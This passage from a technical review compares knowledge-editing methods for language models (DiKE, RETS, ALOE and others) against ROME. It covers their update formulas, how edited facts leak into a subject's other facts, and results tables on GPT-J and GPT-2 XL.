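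The scores understate how much leakage fell in GPT-J. On questions about the same subject, the edited object's average probability fell from 54.2% to 10.2%, but the object was still more probable than the right answer on more than 70% of them. The right answer averaged only 3.5% after the edit and 7.0% in the unedited model, so even a small amount of leakage can change the result.

The two added terms also use only the edited question. LTI imitates how strongly a model responds to a fact in its prompt, but its search never uses the model's answers to other questions with that fact present. Cohen and colleagues found that LLaMA kept far more of a subject's other facts with a new fact in its prompt than after a ROME edit, so an obvious extension would be to add those other questions to the comparison.

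LTI also did better on all four leakage tests than adding the subject's other facts to the training examples, and it needs no extra facts. Limiting the size of the weight changes worked poorly. When Zhang and colleagues relaxed FT-L's limit enough for edits to succeed on paraphrases, leakage became severe.

### Separating the edited fact from the others

Zhang and colleagues also propose DiKE, the editor with the highest scores in the FINE-KED table. It tries to divide the information about the subject before making the edit. A small trained network, the disentangler, takes the hidden state at the last subject token, h_s, and the state at the end of the prompt, h_r. From these it produces two vectors, z_r for the edited relation and z_u for the subject's other facts. Another network combines them again:

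h_s ≈ W₅z_r + W₆z_u

Training encourages the model to answer questions about the edited relation when z_r replaces the subject's state, and questions about other relations when z_u replaces it. Other loss terms push the two vectors apart and make their combination match the original state.

To make an edit, DiKE leaves z_u alone and searches for a change to z_r that makes the model give the new answer. It then writes the result into the weights with

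Ŵ = W + (W₃ᵀW₃ + I)⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is MEMIT's update for the new value, and W₃ is the matrix the disentangler uses to read z_u from the subject's state. The factor in front of Δ shrinks changes that would disturb z_u. If W₃ multiplies the length of a vector in some principal direction by σ, the factor multiplies the edit's change in that direction by 1/(1 + σ²), which leaves all of it when σ is 0 and a tenth when σ is 3.

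This factor acts on the output side of the matrix, so it doesn't change which keys trigger the edit. Two prompts with the same key still receive the same vector, and DiKE works by making that vector less harmful to other relations. In tests on Llama-3-8B, results were much worse when Zhang and colleagues edited the original subject state instead of z_r. Removing the constraint on z_u from the weight update hurt results less. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from how DiKE finds the new value.

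On FINE-KED, DiKE scored 71.3% in GPT-J, 21 points above ROME but 16 points below the unedited model. It generalised slightly less well than ROME to CounterFact paraphrases in GPT-J, scoring 96.1% compared with 99.7% for ROME and 95.2% for MEMIT. DiKE's Neighbourhood Score was 79.3%, slightly higher than ROME's 75.9%.

DiKE needs data to train a disentangler for each model, but the same disentangler then works for every edit. Zhang and colleagues deliberately tested it on mostly new subjects, and only 1.4% of the edited subjects in FINE-KED had appeared in its training data.

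Another test edited up to eight facts about one subject at once. DiKE's edits succeeded nearly every time in most settings, while ROME's success rate fell sharply. If all eight facts had exactly the same key, the matrix would have to return the same vector for all of them. But FINE-KED's prompts put the relation before the subject's name, so the keys may have differed enough to help. Repeating the test with the name first would show whether the disentangled values can share a key.

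### Writing the edit after the relation

Another option is to edit at a token where the key already depends on the relation. Guo and colleagues showed that the subject's own token can meet this condition in a diffusion language model. In an autoregressive model, however, the edit has to move to a later token.

Liu and colleagues do this with an editor called RETS, which they based on their tracing experiment on relations. RETS edits layer 36 of GPT-2 XL, where the model has already gathered its candidate answers. It makes the edit at the last relation token, such as "in" in "The Louvre is located in". The key at that token can include both the subject and the relation, so it can differ between questions about the Louvre's location and its architect.

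Moving the edit creates the opposite problem. "The British Museum is located in" has the same relation and ends in the same words, so its key may be close to the edited one. RETS therefore collects keys from prompts with the edited relation and other subjects, and protects them by adding them to ROME's covariance:

Ŵ = W + Λ((C + K_pK_pᵀ)⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

K_p holds the protected keys, and Λ scales the change so that Ŵk\* = v\*. Protection can work here because the protected keys differ from k\*.

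A small example shows how the constraint affects the edit gain. Keys have four dimensions, for "is located in", the Louvre, other museums and "was designed by", and C is the identity. We add ten protected keys, five equal to (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0) and five equal to (0.9, 0, −0.4, 0).

| Prompt | Key | Gain without the constraint | Gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is located in | (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
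| Another museum is located in | (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| The Louvre was designed by | (0, 0.4, 0, 0.9) | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Protecting the relation for other subjects makes the edit rely more on the subject. This reduces leakage to other museums but increases leakage to the Louvre's other facts. The published scores show the same tradeoff, but a more favorable one than in the example.

| Model | Editor | Other relations | Neighbourhood prompts | Paraphrases | Fluency |
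|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 41.1 | 76.0 | 96.4 | 622.6 |
| | RETS | 78.5 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 577.4 |
| | RETS, no constraint | 86.9 | 35.1 | 67.2 | 626.1 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 48.5 | 79.4 | 99.0 | 620.5 |
| | RETS | 83.3 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 542.4 |
| | RETS, no constraint | 90.7 | 23.7 | 82.0 | 618.1 |

In GPT-2 XL, the constraint raised the score on neighbourhood prompts by 33.5 points and lowered the relation score by 8.4. RETS was still well ahead of ROME on other relations, but it did worse on neighbourhood prompts and failed on more than a quarter of paraphrases. The paraphrase failures follow from the design, because the key now depends on how the prompt expresses the relation. For example, "The Louvre can be found in" may not trigger an edit made with "is located in".

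The constraint also seems to cause the loss of fluency, since RETS without it was about as fluent as ROME. This is possibly because separating similar keys requires a larger update, which could disturb more of the ordinary text the model generates. In the small example, the constraint makes the update 1.6 times as large.

Liu and colleagues call RETS the most balanced editor, based on the average of efficacy, paraphrase success and the two specificity scores. On that average, RETS scores higher than ROME in GPT-2 XL (79.7 versus 78.4) but lower in GPT-J (80.7 versus 81.7). RETS is clearly better than ROME at preserving the subject's other facts, but clearly worse at making the edit work in many wordings.

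In principle, RETS should also help with the Obama example, because it doesn't key the edit to the word "Louvre". The main comparison doesn't test prompts of this kind, and the edit could still leak into them if the question ends in words similar to the edited prompt's, as "Obama was born in" does.

### Learning when to apply an edit

*ALOE* (2026) gives each edit an address based on the full request, including both subject and relation, and learns which queries should match it. The score for a query x and an edit request t is

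score(x, t) = c⟨Qh(x), k_t⟩

where h(x) represents the query, k_t is a normalised vector computed from the request by a learned matrix, and Q is another learned matrix. The angle brackets denote a dot product, and c sets the scale. A high score means that the query falls within the scope of the edit.

Training raises the scores of paraphrases above those of other prompts, including some about the same subject but a different relation, which are harder to reject than random text. For the Louvre edit, "The Louvre can be found in" should match and "The Louvre was designed by" should not. ALOE can in principle make this distinction because its score depends on the whole query, not only on the text up to the name.

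It is less clear whether it also stops loud facts. "The Louvre is located in Rome. Obama was born in" contains the full edited statement, so it may resemble the edit request even though it asks about something else. Storing edits separately does not guarantee that this leakage stops. WISE, which also uses a gate to decide when an edit applies, did very badly on distracting neighbours.

### How the repairs compare

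Every repair with published scores has results for GPT-J. In each table cell, the number before the arrow is ROME's score and the number after it is the score with the repair, both from the same study. The unedited model's score is in brackets.

| Repair | Subject's other facts | Edited statement before the question | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADR | 11.9 → 27.8 (79.7) | 30.4 → 49.4 (62.0) | 99.6 → 96.4 | 80.3 → 80.9 |
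| LTI | 6.8 → 28.4 (80.4) | 32.6 → 49.7 (64.8) | 99.3 → 96.3 | 79.6 → 81.9 |
| DiKE | 50.3 → 71.3 (87.6) | – | 99.7 → 96.1 | 75.9 → 79.3 |
| RETS | 48.5 → 83.3 (100) | – | 99.0 → 74.2 | 79.4 → 65.5 |

The scores for the subject's other facts come from four different sets of prompts, so a higher score doesn't mean a better repair. ROME's score in the same model ranges from 6.8% to 50.3% across these sets, a larger difference than any of the repairs made. A fairer measure might be the share of ROME's loss that each repair recovered, which is 23% for SADR, 29% for LTI, 56% for DiKE and 68% for RETS.

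Even these shares favour repairs that had easier tests. RETS had to preserve answers that the unedited model ranked first, while the answers in the SADR and LTI tests often had low probabilities before the edit. On those tests, a repair can remove most of the leaked probability and still fail, as LTI did on many questions. The four repairs could therefore rank differently if they were tested on the same prompts.

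The drops in paraphrase score are easier to compare, because all four studies took their paraphrases at least partly from CounterFact and ROME scored at least 99% in each. SADR, LTI and DiKE lost 3 to 4 points, and RETS lost 25. SADR and LTI are also the simplest to adopt, because they change only the search for v\* and need no extra training data.
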